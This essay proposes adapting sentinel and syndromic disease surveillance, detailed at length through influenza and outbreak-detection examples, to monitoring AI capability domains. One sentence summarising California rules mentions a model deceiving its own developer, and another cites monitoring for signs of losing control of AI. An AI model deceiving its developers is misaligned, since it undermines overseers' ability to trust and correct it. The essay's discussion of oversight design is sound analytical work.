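# Sentinel and syndromic surveillance as models for monitoring AI capability domains

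## What are sentinel and syndromic surveillance, and why apply them to AI?

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data about disease for people who can act on the results. In sentinel surveillance, health agencies closely monitor a specific condition, using a standard method, at a limited set of chosen sites. In syndromic surveillance, they monitor nonspecific signs of illness in near real time, before diagnosis, and look for departures from the usual level.

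People who monitor AI have a similar pair of tasks. Developers and governments already test AI models for certain abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, but there may be other abilities that matter as much and that nobody tests for. Public health surveillance could offer a way to monitor both, though how much of it applies to AI depends on the details of how disease surveillance works.

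### How health agencies watch for disease

A network of English family doctors is a good example of sentinel surveillance. The Oxford-RCGP Research and Surveillance Centre has collected data on infections since 1957. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, 2026) dates the centre's sentinel work to 1967 and its virus testing to 1993. *Commissioning Letter* (de Lusignan, 2025) describes the 2025–26 season, in which more than 2,000 practices share de-identified patient records and over 150 of them also take samples. A doctor swabs a patient within seven days of the first symptoms, records a diagnosis and sends the swab to one of two public laboratories. Both test for influenza A and B, the COVID-19 virus and respiratory syncytial virus, and one also tests for four other groups of viruses. The practice earns £12.50 for each valid sample and typically has the result within ten days.

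The doctors work from a case definition, the written criteria for whether an observation counts as a case. For "influenza-like illness", the network requires an acute respiratory infection with a temperature of at least 38°C (older people may have no fever), a cough, general symptoms such as headache or muscle pain, a sudden onset, and no more plausible diagnosis. About half of the patients who meet these criteria in the sampling practices have influenza, and a swab test shows which ones. Officials can then follow the share of positive swabs from week to week. The UK Health Security Agency's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2026) reported that 11.8% of family doctors' swabs were positive for influenza in the fourth week of the year, down from 14.4% a week earlier.

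UKHSA also runs a syndromic system on emergency-department records. Its *Emergency department syndromic surveillance system bulletin (England)* (2025) for the week to 5 October covers 136 departments, which send anonymised data automatically every day. On the Monday of that week they recorded 42,578 attendances, 24,519 of them with a diagnosis code. Clinicians assign these codes from signs and symptoms, without laboratory confirmation. Analysts then group the codes into indicators such as gastroenteritis or scarlet fever and, where possible, compare each with a seasonal baseline built on data since April 2018, excluding the pandemic. Attendances for influenza-like illness and scarlet fever were above baseline that week, and those for asthma were below it. In the larger American equivalent, more than 7,500 health-care facilities contribute data daily and analysts can see a visit within 24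 hours, according to *About NSSP* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The American records include the "chief complaint", the patient's main reason for coming.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Syndromic Surveillance* traces the idea to a 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee, when a parasite in the water supply affected over 400,000 people. Investigators later found that sales of antidiarrhoeal medicines had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak. This argument relies on hindsight, since nobody was monitoring the sales at the time and nobody knows how officials would have interpreted them.

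Event-based surveillance collects reports of unusual events, in any form, from the media, clinicians, laboratories or the public. *An indicator framework for the monitoring and evaluation of event-based surveillance systems* (2024) describes how health authorities use it in communities, in clinics, at border crossings and on the internet. One internet system, Epiwatch, searches the web for words that could accompany a new illness; the University of Nebraska Medical Center gives "syndrome" and "pneumonia" as examples. According to Public Health Post's *Public Health Surveillance*, Epiwatch found 775% more reports of rash-like illness in 2022 than in 2021. The reports peaked in early May, around when doctors confirmed the first case in that year's mpox outbreak, so the rise fits the outbreak but is weak evidence that Epiwatch gave early warning.

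In notifiable-disease surveillance, the state lists certain diseases, and doctors and laboratories must by law report every case they find. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues call this the foundation of communicable disease surveillance in the United States in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*. Reports there pass from local to state health departments and on to the CDC. In England, a national database collects laboratories' test results for notifiable infections, including influenza and COVID-19, according to UKHSA's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2025).

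The labels overlap in practice. UKHSA's bulletin describes its emergency-department system as both sentinel and syndromic, presumably because only some departments take part, and the family-doctor network supplies data to the agency's syndromic system for tracking gastroenteritis. Strictly, "sentinel" refers to the choice of reporting sites and "syndromic" to what is monitored there. For AI, the important contrast is between monitoring a named target closely and monitoring loosely for anything unusual.

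### The division of labour

Officials use sentinel surveillance to estimate how common a known disease is. The swabs provide a usable estimate for influenza because doctors choose patients by similar rules and every laboratory runs the same test. The tests can't detect a virus outside their panel, so a patient with a new infection would test negative.

Syndromic surveillance is used for the vaguer purpose of detecting whether anything unusual is happening. A new respiratory virus, for example, could raise attendances for cough and fever before anyone had a test for it. The figures are less precise, and UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance*, a guide to the agency's public data, tells readers not to use them to estimate the number of cases or to compare levels between areas. Officials also can't identify the cause from a rise in coughs alone. Somebody has to take specimens from the patients and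 send them to a laboratory for identification. A syndromic system therefore needs a referral route, a fixed path by which an unexplained finding reaches a person able to identify it.

Getsova and Rangelova (2026), in *Syndromic Surveillance*, use COVID-19 to show that disease lists miss new diseases. The illness was unknown to medicine until physicians in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, so no country could have had it on a list. They propose supplementing the lists with syndromic and event-based systems. The World Health Organization likewise holds, in *Surveillance for respiratory viruses of epidemic and pandemic potential*, that no single system can meet every need. It advises countries to combine several systems like tiles in a mosaic, each matched to a stated objective.

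### How to judge a surveillance system

Epidemiologists commonly use four measures to evaluate these systems. Sensitivity is the share of real events that a system detects. Specificity is the share of event-free periods in which it raises no alarm. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to real events. Timeliness is the delay between the start of an event and its detection. Buehler and colleagues measure a longer interval, from a person's exposure to the disease until officials intervene, which includes the time people spend deciding what to do.

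An invented example shows why good scores on the first two measures do not guarantee a good score on the third. Suppose analysts check a system once a week for 1,000 weeks, and a real outbreak begins in 5 of them. With a sensitivity of 80%, the system detects 4 of the 5. With a specificity of 95%, it also raises a false alarm in about 50 of the 995 quiet weeks. Investigators then face some 54 alarms, of which 4 are real, a positive predictive value of about 7%. In general, if *p* is the share of periods in which a real event begins,

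positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [(sensitivity × *p*) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real ones. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that as long as bioterrorist attacks are extremely rare, almost every alarm will have another cause. Lowering the alarm threshold makes this worse. If it raises sensitivity to 100% but cuts specificity to 90%, investigators catch all 5 outbreaks but must work through about 100 false alarms. Better data or a better detection algorithm can sometimes improve sensitivity or specificity without reducing the other.

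Getsova and Rangelova report a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 92% for emergency-department data, the best of the sources they reviewed, but they warn that such figures summarise dissimilar studies without weighting them. One study in their review, with a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 97%, appears to have compared patients' complaints with their later diagnoses, which measures how well a system sorts patients rather than how well it detects outbreaks. Sensitivity is the hardest of the four measures to establish in any field, because evaluators need an independent record of the events the system missed.

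### The problem of unlisted AI abilities

People who monitor AI usually divide its abilities into areas called capability domains and track each one as a unit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a safety research agenda, lists the usual domains: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge; psychological manipulation; AI research and development; and autonomous action. For each domain, monitors run capability evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do.

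Monitors need separate tests for each domain because a new model may improve greatly at one kind of task and barely at another. This is partly because developers can generate large numbers of programming and mathematics problems for training whose answers a computer can check, but have no comparable supply for skills such as handling laboratory equipment. Improvement in one domain is therefore a poor guide to improvement in another, and an average score across domains can hide both changes.

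Testing each domain separately helps only with the domains on the list. OpenAI did not train GPT-3, its 2020 text model, specifically to write software, but its researchers later found that it could write simple programs. The Singapore document says that people often discover unexpected capabilities and limitations after a system has been built and released, though it gives no count. It adds that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, so testers can miss capabilities even in a listed domain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that tests before release cover the failures testers anticipate, while real use produces others.

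At least one AI developer's plan for catching unexpected risks looks thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the documents in which leading developers explain how they manage severe risks. One developer scored 25% for its efforts to identify novel risks after release. The reviewers credited its stated concern for novel risks and its intention to monitor models in use, but found no explicit process for uncovering such risks during use.

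### Capability, tendency and harm

"Monitoring AI" can mean tracking what a model can do, what it tends to do (which the Singapore document calls its propensity), or the harm that results. For example, a tester who asks a model to find a security vulnerability in a program is measuring capability. A tester who gives the model an unrelated task and watches whether it looks for vulnerabilities anyway is measuring propensity. A hospital that reports a computer break-in carried out with the model's help is recording harm.

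A model may have a dangerous ability for months before anyone uses it to do damage. Harm can also rise while ability stays the same, because more people are using the system. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate three influences on any raw count of AI incidents: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how readily people report what they see. Epidemiologists get a rate by dividing the count by the exposure, which is the amount of use or contact in which harm could occur. Even a perfect rate of harm would give little direct evidence of what a model can do, and that evidence would come late.

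Existing reporting laws mainly cover harm that has already happened. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10 and other serious incidents within 15. California's rules for developers of the most advanced models also cover a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. That clause concerns a tendency and applies before any harm has occurred. Neither law's definition of a reportable incident covers the mere discovery of a new ability. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal that would come closer to notifiable reporting for capabilities. It describes an early-warning system through which people would share information about AI capabilities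 that have both civilian and dangerous uses.

### The proposed correspondence

| Element | In disease surveillance | Possible counterpart for AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A family practice that swabs patients | A testing institute or laboratory that gives each new model the same tests |
| Case definition | Written criteria for influenza-like illness | Written criteria for counting an ability as present: the task, the tools allowed, the success rate required |
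| Symptom | An unexplained rise in attendances for cough or rash | An unexplained change in what people use a model for, or in what it produces |
| Laboratory confirmation | A virus test on the patient's swab | A controlled evaluation that reproduces the suspected ability |

The rows for site and case definition are easy to apply to AI because capability evaluations already resemble them. The symptom row is far more speculative. Infections commonly cause fever and cough before anyone identifies the virus, but nobody has shown that a new AI ability produces comparably regular signs.

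Event-based surveillance has closer parallels in AI monitoring. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) outlines a search of public sources for signs that people are losing control of AI systems, with analysts following corporate filings on chip purchases, activity in model repositories and developers' accounts of strange behaviour by AI agents. *Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025) describes an organisation of that name that scans open sources for emerging global catastrophes, which is event-based surveillance rather than sentinel surveillance.

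Published work that borrows from epidemiology mostly concerns AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues sort types of incident into phases, from rare to endemic. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, adopt standard case definitions and separate exposure from harm. They justify the comparison by arguing that AI systems, like pathogens, meet populations of unknown size, that exposure is hard to measure, and that reporting is patchy. These reasons support treating harms epidemiologically, but they do not automatically apply to capabilities. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes scoring the advice that deployed systems give to professionals, and calls the framework analogous to epidemiology rather than a form of it.

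No published study appears to apply a sentinel or syndromic design to AI capability domains, so this use of the two designs is largely a proposal. The general aim of monitoring AI is older. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) recommended that governments follow AI progress for early warning, partly by tracking where developers use large amounts of computing power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) favours collecting data on the use, spread, capabilities and unexpected impacts of advanced systems. The nearest precedent in method is *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), which recommends that hospitals organise their monitoring around abilities that many clinical tasks share, such as summarising or translating, instead of checking each task separately. This might reveal a weakness in summarising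 across discharge letters and referral notes that a check on either alone could miss.

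## How does each design turn observations into a warning?

Simple probability explains why a sentinel network can miss a rare strain even when every clinic and laboratory does its job, and why most syndromic surveillance alarms are false. The same calculations would apply to AI monitoring based on either design.

### What a sentinel network can catch

In the United States, the sentinel sites for influenza are mostly clinics that volunteer. *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks* (Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers, 2012) describes how states recruit them. The CDC advises each state to have one regularly reporting provider per 250,000 residents, and at least ten in all. Texas had 205 providers in the 2009–10 season, but only about half reported in most weeks, and providers regularly dropped out.

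North Carolina's clinics are typical. Each week, a provider reports how many patients it saw with influenza-like illness and sends up to ten specimens to the state laboratory, according to *For Providers*, a page from the state's health department (NCDHHS). The laboratory tests them for influenza and the COVID-19 virus and identifies the influenza subtype. Every two weeks, it sends some of the positive specimens to a national reference centre for more detailed genetic and antigenic analysis, as NCDHHS explains elsewhere. WHO's *Implementing the integrated sentinel surveillance of influenza and other respiratory viruses* covers the same process, from screening patients to sequencing the virus and sharing the data.

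Only the later links can reveal a new strain. A clinic's test may show just that a patient has influenza A. If the state laboratory finds that the virus matches none of the subtypes it can test for, it has a reason to send the specimen on. A sentinel network can therefore find something new, as long as it is similar enough to a listed target to test positive at the first step.

The specimen also has to reach the laboratory. Suppose a strain accounts for a share *p* of the infections among swabbed patients, and the laboratory examines *n* specimens. Each specimen has a probability of 1 − *p* of not containing the strain. If the specimens are independent, the probability that none of them contains it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

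chance of catching the strain = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 100 specimens, the chance of detecting a strain is 87% if it makes up 2% of infections and 39% if it makes up 0.5%. Testing 100 specimens a week for four weeks would raise the chance for the rarer strain to 87% as well, because the chance depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the expected number of positive specimens, which is two in both of the 87% cases.

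The formula also shows what officials can conclude from negative results. If a strain caused 3% of infections, a batch of 100 specimens would miss it about 5% of the time. A hundred negative results are therefore good evidence that the strain causes less than about 3% of infections, but not that it is absent.

Planners choose the rarest strain they want to detect, then use the formula to calculate how many specimens they need. Under the *US 2025-26 Influenza Season Surveillance Guidance* from the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), states should plan to detect a novel influenza A virus at 1 in 700 when influenza is circulating widely. The goal in APHL's *strategy for summer influenza surveillance* is only 1 in 4, presumably because ordinary influenza is so rare in summer that a novel virus would make up more of the total. For a 95% chance of detection, the formula gives about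 2,100 specimens for the first goal and 11 for the second.

The rare-strain goal of 2,100 specimens is national, so states share it. The goals come from CDC and APHL's *Influenza Virologic Surveillance Right Size Roadmap* (2022), a planning guide first released in 2013. In *Influenza Virologic Surveillance*, New Jersey's health department used the guide's calculator to find its share, which was 59 prescreened specimens in the high season and 17 in the low season. New Jersey has just under 3% of the American population, and 59 is just under 3% of 2,100, so the calculator seems to divide the work by population. The state needed 136 unscreened specimens a week to follow the ordinary course of the season.

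All of these numbers assume that specimens are independent and that swabbed patients resemble everyone else with the infection, but neither assumption is quite true. A laboratory learns little more from ten swabs from one school outbreak than from one swab. Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, also point out that common sample-size methods often ignore biases in which infections are detected and which samples are characterised. For example, if people with a milder strain are half as likely to see a doctor, a strain that causes 2% of infections makes up about 1% of specimens, and the chance of finding it in 100 specimens falls from 87% to a little under 64%.

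### Where to put the sites

Besides adding specimens, a network can improve by moving its sites. In *Optimizing influenza sentinel surveillance at the state level*, Polgreen, Chen and colleagues (2009) studied Iowa, where 56% of the population lived within 20 miles of one of 22 volunteer sites. They used a maximal coverage model, which picks sites to maximize the number of people living within a chosen distance of one. The best single location covered 15% of the state and the best pair 25%, with smaller gains after that. Ten well-chosen sites matched the coverage of the existing 22. Moving all 22 to the model's locations would have covered more than 75% of the population, nearly 600,000 more people than the existing sites did.

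A computer can't check every possible combination of sites, so researchers usually have it build the network one site at a time, always adding the site that improves it most. Mathematicians have proved that, for coverage problems, this "greedy" procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible result, and in practice it often does better.

Coverage is only a proxy for what officials want to know. Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues (2013) returned to Iowa in *How many suffice?*, using two million insurance billing records from eight influenza seasons to simulate which cases each possible network would have detected. They compared these networks with the 19 sites the state had in 2007. A redesigned network needed 17 sites to measure the amount of illness as well as the existing 19 did, but only about eight to match them in showing when the season started, peaked and ended. The exact numbers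 are uncertain because the records came from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and used diagnosis codes instead of laboratory results. But the difference between the two tasks is large, and it makes sense because a season's timing is similar across a state, so a few sites can show it.

Scarpino and colleagues extended this reasoning in Texas. They simulated a provider in each postal area, with reporting as patchy as that of real providers, and built networks by repeatedly adding the provider that most improved predictions of statewide hospital admissions for influenza and pneumonia. Only two of the first ten chosen were in major population centres. Influenza in San Antonio, Austin and Dallas tends to rise and fall together, so a second big-city clinic mostly duplicates the first one's data, while a rural clinic adds new information. The resulting networks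 predicted admissions better than networks that maximised coverage. When the researchers designed networks on data from 2001 to 2007 and tested them on 2008, the advantage mostly held, though it faded in large networks because 222 weeks of history were too few to fit so many providers.

The method learns from past seasons, which is a weakness if the aim is to find something new. Scarpino and colleagues warn that a network tuned to seasonal influenza may be unsuitable for emerging pandemic strains, which may not spread in the same geographic pattern. They cite research from Beijing in which large hospitals gave the best information on seasonal influenza, while smaller provincial hospitals were more useful for H5N1 bird flu.

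Designers have to assume something about how a disease would spread to place surveillance sites for it before it exists. *Novel surveillance design exploiting network analysis for efficient, rapid detection* (Pople, Donker and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind a system that began in England in 2025 for new strains of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea in hospital patients. The researchers assumed that patients would carry a new strain from one hospital to another, and used a year of national admissions to map 1.2 million such movements among 137 hospital groups. They then simulated 13,700 outbreaks, 100 starting in each group, and chose sites one at a time, each time picking the site that would make the first detection earliest.

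The best 20 sites detected the new strain 27% sooner on average than 20 random ones. Each site sends only ten specimens a month for sequencing. Sequencing every case at the same sites would have required about 50% more specimens and brought detection forward by only 2%. The strain had reached an average of 3.6 hospital groups by the time the chosen sites found it. The choice of sites changed little when the researchers varied how easily the strain spread and how long patients could carry it, with 18 of the 20 appearing on every list. When they assumed that only patients with a history of the infection could carry the strain, and kept the other assumptions the same, 14 of the 20 remained. These results come from simulations, and a strain that spread mainly through food, for example, would not spread along the modelled routes.

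Christakis and Fowler (2010) applied a similar idea to people in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*. An infection tends to reach people at the centre of a social network early, but mapping a whole network is expensive. They avoided this by choosing people at random, asking them to name friends, and monitoring the friends. Someone with many friends has more chances of being named, so the friends are better connected on average than the people who named them. If people have an average of *μ* contacts, with variance *σ*², a named friend has an average of *μ* + *σ*²/*μ*. With a mean of 10 and a variance of 40, a named friend has 14 contacts on average.

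They tested the method at Harvard College in the autumn of 2009, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, with 319 randomly chosen students and 425 of their friends. The epidemic among the friends ran 13.9 days ahead of that in the random group, based on diagnoses at the university health service. When the researchers analysed the same data day by day, as they would have arrived, they could tell the groups apart on day 16, which was 46 days before the estimated peak.

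Students' own reports of symptoms gave a lead of only 3.2 days. In these reports, 32% of the students said they had influenza, while medical staff diagnosed it in only 8%, or about 60 people. The longer lead, which comes from the diagnoses, is therefore based on few cases and may partly reflect which students went to a doctor. The friends fell ill first by both measures, but a planner would be unwise to count on two weeks of warning.

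Even well-placed sites can detect some outbreaks late. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network that tests sewage from incoming international flights at 20 major airports. The network took an average of 14 days to detect an outbreak that began in Geneva and 67 days for one that began in Kalemie, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Few people fly abroad from places like Kalemie, and some outbreaks had to spread to a second city before any infected traveller reached a sentinel airport. Adding more airports helped little once the network had 10 to 20 well-chosen ones.

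Sentinel networks can also have aims other than speed. *Balancing Human Mobility and Health Care Coverage in Sentinel Surveillance* describes a redesign of Brazil's network that covers all 34 of the country's Indigenous health districts while still following the main travel routes. The redesign keeps the number of sentinel cities at 199 but changes 108 of them.

### From a complaint to an alarm

A syndromic system begins with what a patient tells a nurse or receptionist, such as "fever, bad cough since Sunday". Software searches the record for key words, or for a diagnosis code if a clinician has entered one, and assigns the visit to a category, called a syndrome, such as respiratory illness. The system then counts the day's visits for each syndrome.

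Syndromic surveillance misses many of the people who fall ill in an outbreak. Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018), in *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, estimated how many cases would be missed by each of England's four data sources: a telephone helpline, family doctors in working hours, out-of-hours doctors and emergency departments. By their central estimates, out of 100,000 people ill with pandemic influenza, about 10,000 would see a family doctor in working hours. About 6,400 of those would go to a practice that supplied data, and doctors would record only about 380 of them under the code for influenza-like illness.

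A pandemic is large enough to show up in the data anyway, as the simulated influenza outbreaks in the study consistently did, but a local outbreak may be too small. Colón-González and colleagues also simulated contamination of a public water supply with *Cryptosporidium*, the parasite behind the Milwaukee outbreak. If it made 1,000 people ill in the large metropolitan area they modelled, their estimates imply that about 11 would appear in the family-doctor data as cases of diarrhoea, spread over several days among the many patients who have diarrhoea for other reasons. They concluded that the English systems were unlikely to detect outbreaks smaller than this. The emergency-department data helped detect influenza but not the parasite.

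The system then compares the day's count with the baseline, the count expected if nothing unusual is happening. Visits vary with the weekday, the season and public holidays, so England's statistical model uses past records to estimate an expected count for each day. It also adjusts for the number of patients or the total activity the data cover. The system flags any count above an upper limit as an "exceedance".

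Checking each day separately can miss a slow rise, in which every day is somewhat high but none is remarkable. Many systems therefore use a cumulative sum, which carries part of each day's excess forward to the next. Analysts first express the day's count as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the baseline. They then calculate

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

and raise an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The constant *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation: only the part of *z* above *k* adds to the total. Taking the maximum with zero stops a run of quiet days from building up a credit that would hide a later rise.

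Suppose the baseline is 100 visits a day, the standard deviation is 10, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 4.

| Day | Visits | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 115 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 118 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 119 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The alarm goes off on day five. A rule that required a single day more than two standard deviations above the baseline (over 120 visits) would not have triggered an alarm by then.

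If daily counts were independent and normally distributed, this version would raise a false alarm about once every 340 days and take about eight days to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. In practice, false alarms are more frequent than the theory predicts, because something like a cold spell can push counts up for a week. This version can also miss very gradual change, because the model may absorb a rise that lasts for months into the baseline.

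### Why most alarms are false

When events are rare, most alarms are false. If a system checks every day for an event that happens once in 1,000 days, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.975, only about 3.5% of its alarms are real.

Most agencies also watch many streams of data at once, such as several syndromes in each of several regions. With 20 independent streams, each with a specificity of 0.975, the probability of no false alarms on a day without a real event is 0.975^20, or about 60%, so at least one stream raises a false alarm on about 40% of such days. To get the whole set back to one false-alarm day in 40, each stream would have to raise a false alarm only about once in 790 days, and it would then miss more real events.

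Another option is to act only when two streams raise an alarm on the same day. If the streams are independent, this cuts false-alarm days from 40% to about 9%, but it helps only if a real outbreak would show up in two streams at once. In practice, streams are rarely independent. A heatwave or a change in how hospitals enter codes can set off several together, and their agreement is then weak evidence of an outbreak.

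Colón-González and colleagues report that about 0.8% of exceedances in England lead to public health action, so staff have to sort through many alarms to find the few that need a response. This percentage isn't quite a positive predictive value, because a rise in illness can be real and still require no response. The burden on staff depends on how much work each alarm takes. They can spend a few minutes checking the previous week's data every day, but it would be too much to send investigators to several hospitals that often.

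*Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006) measured the trade-off between early detection and false alarms. The researchers had no real outbreaks to test on, so they simulated 3,000 outbreaks in three sizes and added them, one at a time, to real records of visits to 17 clinics around Norfolk, Virginia. A statistical model forecast each day's respiratory visits, and a cumulative sum tracked the gap between the forecast and the actual count. For comparison, the researchers also simulated how long clinicians would take to find a first case by blood test, which averaged about four days. The ranges in the table span the results for the three outbreak sizes.

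| Specificity | False alarms | Outbreaks detected at all | Detected before clinicians found a case | Average time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | One every 10 days | 94–100% | 51–59% | About 1 day |
| 0.975 | One every 40 days | 82–98% | 19–28% | About 8 hours |

Cutting false alarms to a quarter had only a modest effect on whether the system eventually detected an outbreak, but a much larger effect on whether it detected the outbreak first, which is the system's purpose.

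Even the better-looking row may overstate detection. At a specificity of 0.90, at least a tenth of the simulated outbreaks had an alarm on the day they began, when hardly anyone could yet have been ill. Chance alone would produce about that many at one false alarm every ten days. If false alarms fell independently, roughly a third of all four-day periods would contain one, so some of the 51–59% were probably coincidences. An official who had dismissed the last nine alarms might well dismiss a coincidental one too. Buckeridge and colleagues add that some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before acting, which could eliminate the whole gain.

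Anthrax is a hard test for a syndromic system, though, because it makes people so ill that doctors order blood cultures, which identify it. Clinicians might take far longer to recognise a mild disease, or one with no test. Getsova and Rangelova report that across many trials syndromic indicators picked up outbreaks 2 to 14 days before standard laboratory reporting. These figures don't contradict Buckeridge's, because how useful a syndromic system looks depends heavily on what it is compared with, and laboratory reports reach officials some time after a clinician has found the first case.

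*Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections* (van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues, 2010) reports a more encouraging result on false alarms. The study applied a method that uses location as well as time to almost eight years of past Dutch hospital admissions, about 290,000 in all. A program drew circles of many sizes on the map and looked for any circle and period with more cases than the usual pattern would predict. To allow for the number of circles tried, it counted a result only if chance would produce one that extreme no more than once a year.

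The program found 35 clusters, about five a year. Two were the country's known large outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia. Another 21 coincided with local influenza or respiratory syncytial virus, and one came from a clerical error that entered a single patient under 28 identities. The researchers found no likely cause for the remaining 11, which could be chance clusters or outbreaks that nobody noticed at the time.

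A health agency could manage five clusters a year. The program's speed was less impressive. With daily analysis, it would have flagged the 1999 Legionnaires' outbreak two days before the national alert and the 2006 outbreak three days after its alert. The study also used discharge diagnoses, on the assumption that hospitals could have sorted patients equally well on the day of admission, so a live system would probably do somewhat worse.

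### Sequencing without a target

A third design, untargeted sequencing, needs neither a named target nor a symptom. A laboratory extracts all the genetic material in a sample, reads millions of short fragments, and uses software to compare them with databases of known organisms. Most fragments come from people, food and harmless bacteria. Analysts look for fragments that resemble a known virus family but match no known member, or for sequences that become steadily more common from one sample to the next.

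Some sequencing is targeted. The English *C. difficile* system sequences whole genomes, but only from patients who have already tested positive for that bacterium, so it can find only unlisted strains of a listed species. Untargeted sequencing could in principle find an unlisted species, including one that infects people who feel well.

A virus may contribute very little of the material in a sample, which makes it easy to miss. The chance of reading at least one of its fragments follows the sentinel formula, with fragments in place of patients. In an invented example where one fragment in 10 million comes from a new virus, a laboratory that reads 10 million fragments has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and one that reads 30 million has a 95% chance. If the virus is 100 times rarer, a 95% chance requires 3 billion fragments. Sequencing costs rise roughly in proportion to the number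 of fragments read, and a single fragment may be too little to identify anything.

Sensitivity and cost therefore depend on the kind of sample, so a figure for throat swabs would not apply to sewage. St-Onge and colleagues list untargeted sequencing as an option for their airport network, but they modelled a targeted test for variants of the COVID-19 virus. They give no price or detection rate for untargeted sequencing.

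Their model does allow a rough estimate of how much a less sensitive test would delay detection. An epidemic grows exponentially at first, so a network that is half as likely to detect each infected traveller would detect the outbreak about one doubling time later, when twice as many are travelling. For the fast-spreading infection in their main example, that is 3.4 days. An untargeted method with a tenth of the sensitivity would detect it a little over three doubling times later, or about 11 days. That delay matters, but it is much smaller than the difference in detection time between an outbreak that starts in Geneva and one that starts in Kalemie. For the slowest infection they considered, which doubles every 26 days, the same loss of sensitivity would delay detection by nearly three months.

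False alarms are a further problem because each sequence is in effect a separate stream. If analysts tracked a million sequences with a specificity of 0.975, each round of samples would produce about 25,000 false alarms. Reducing that to one would require a specificity of 0.999999. Analysts can narrow the search by ignoring sequences from organisms they know to be harmless, or by requiring growth over several rounds, which delays the warning. Someone still has to work out whether whatever remains can infect people and make them ill, which the sequence alone may not show.

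## Which design has found new diseases first?

Sentinel testing found the 2009 pandemic strain of influenza, while a syndromic system in New York missed 49 stomach outbreaks in under three years. Hospital doctors raised the alarm about COVID-19 before any formal system did.

### Two swabs in California

A ten-year-old boy in San Diego County developed a fever, a cough and vomiting on 30 March 2009. The clinic that treated him was helping to test an experimental diagnostic device, so its staff took a swab. The device detected influenza A, but the virus matched none of the human subtypes the device tested for. Following protocol, health workers sent the specimen to reference laboratories, which could not identify the subtype either. CDC received it on 14 April and identified a swine influenza virus the same day.

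A nine-year-old girl in the neighbouring county had fallen ill two days before the boy, and her clinic belonged to an influenza surveillance project. A naval research laboratory in San Diego forwarded her specimen to CDC as influenza A of unknown subtype. CDC identified a virus closely related to the boy's on 17 April, the day the specimen arrived.

CDC's *Swine Influenza A (H1N1) Infection in Two Children* (2009) described the two cases four days later. The viruses carried a combination of genes that nobody had reported before in pigs or people. Neither child was known to have had contact with pigs, and investigators found no connection between the two, which made it more likely that the virus was spreading from person to person. Members of both families had also been ill, including a cousin who developed symptoms three days before the girl, but nobody had tested them.

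No other surveillance data suggested a new virus. Influenza activity was falling in both counties and in California as a whole, so a system that watched for a rise in fevers would probably not have raised an alert. The children's doctors also had little reason for alarm, since both children recovered without complications. The girl received an antibiotic and an antihistamine.

The laboratories were testing for known viruses, and they found a new one because a specimen could test positive for influenza A and still match no listed subtype. That result was useful because the laboratories had a rule for what to do next. Novel influenza A had been a notifiable condition in the United States since 2007, and CDC asks state laboratories to send it every influenza A specimen they can't subtype. Without such a rule, a technician could have recorded "influenza A" and done no further testing.

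The discovery was partly luck, because the boy's swab came from a device trial rather than routine surveillance. But the girl's specimen reached CDC three days later by a separate route, so the discovery did not depend on the trial.

Such a network misses any virus too unlike the listed ones, and it can also miss one that is rare among the patients it samples. When H7N9 bird flu appeared in China in 2013, *Monitoring Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus through National Influenza-like Illness Surveillance, China* (Xu, Havers and colleagues, 2013) reported tests on 20,739 specimens from the ten affected provinces and municipalities. Six contained the virus, and there was no increase in specimens that laboratories could not subtype. At that rate, about one in 3,500, a network would need to test about 10,000 specimens for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Most people with confirmed H7N9 were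 severely ill, so a network that sampled patients with ordinary influenza-like illness was poorly suited to finding it.

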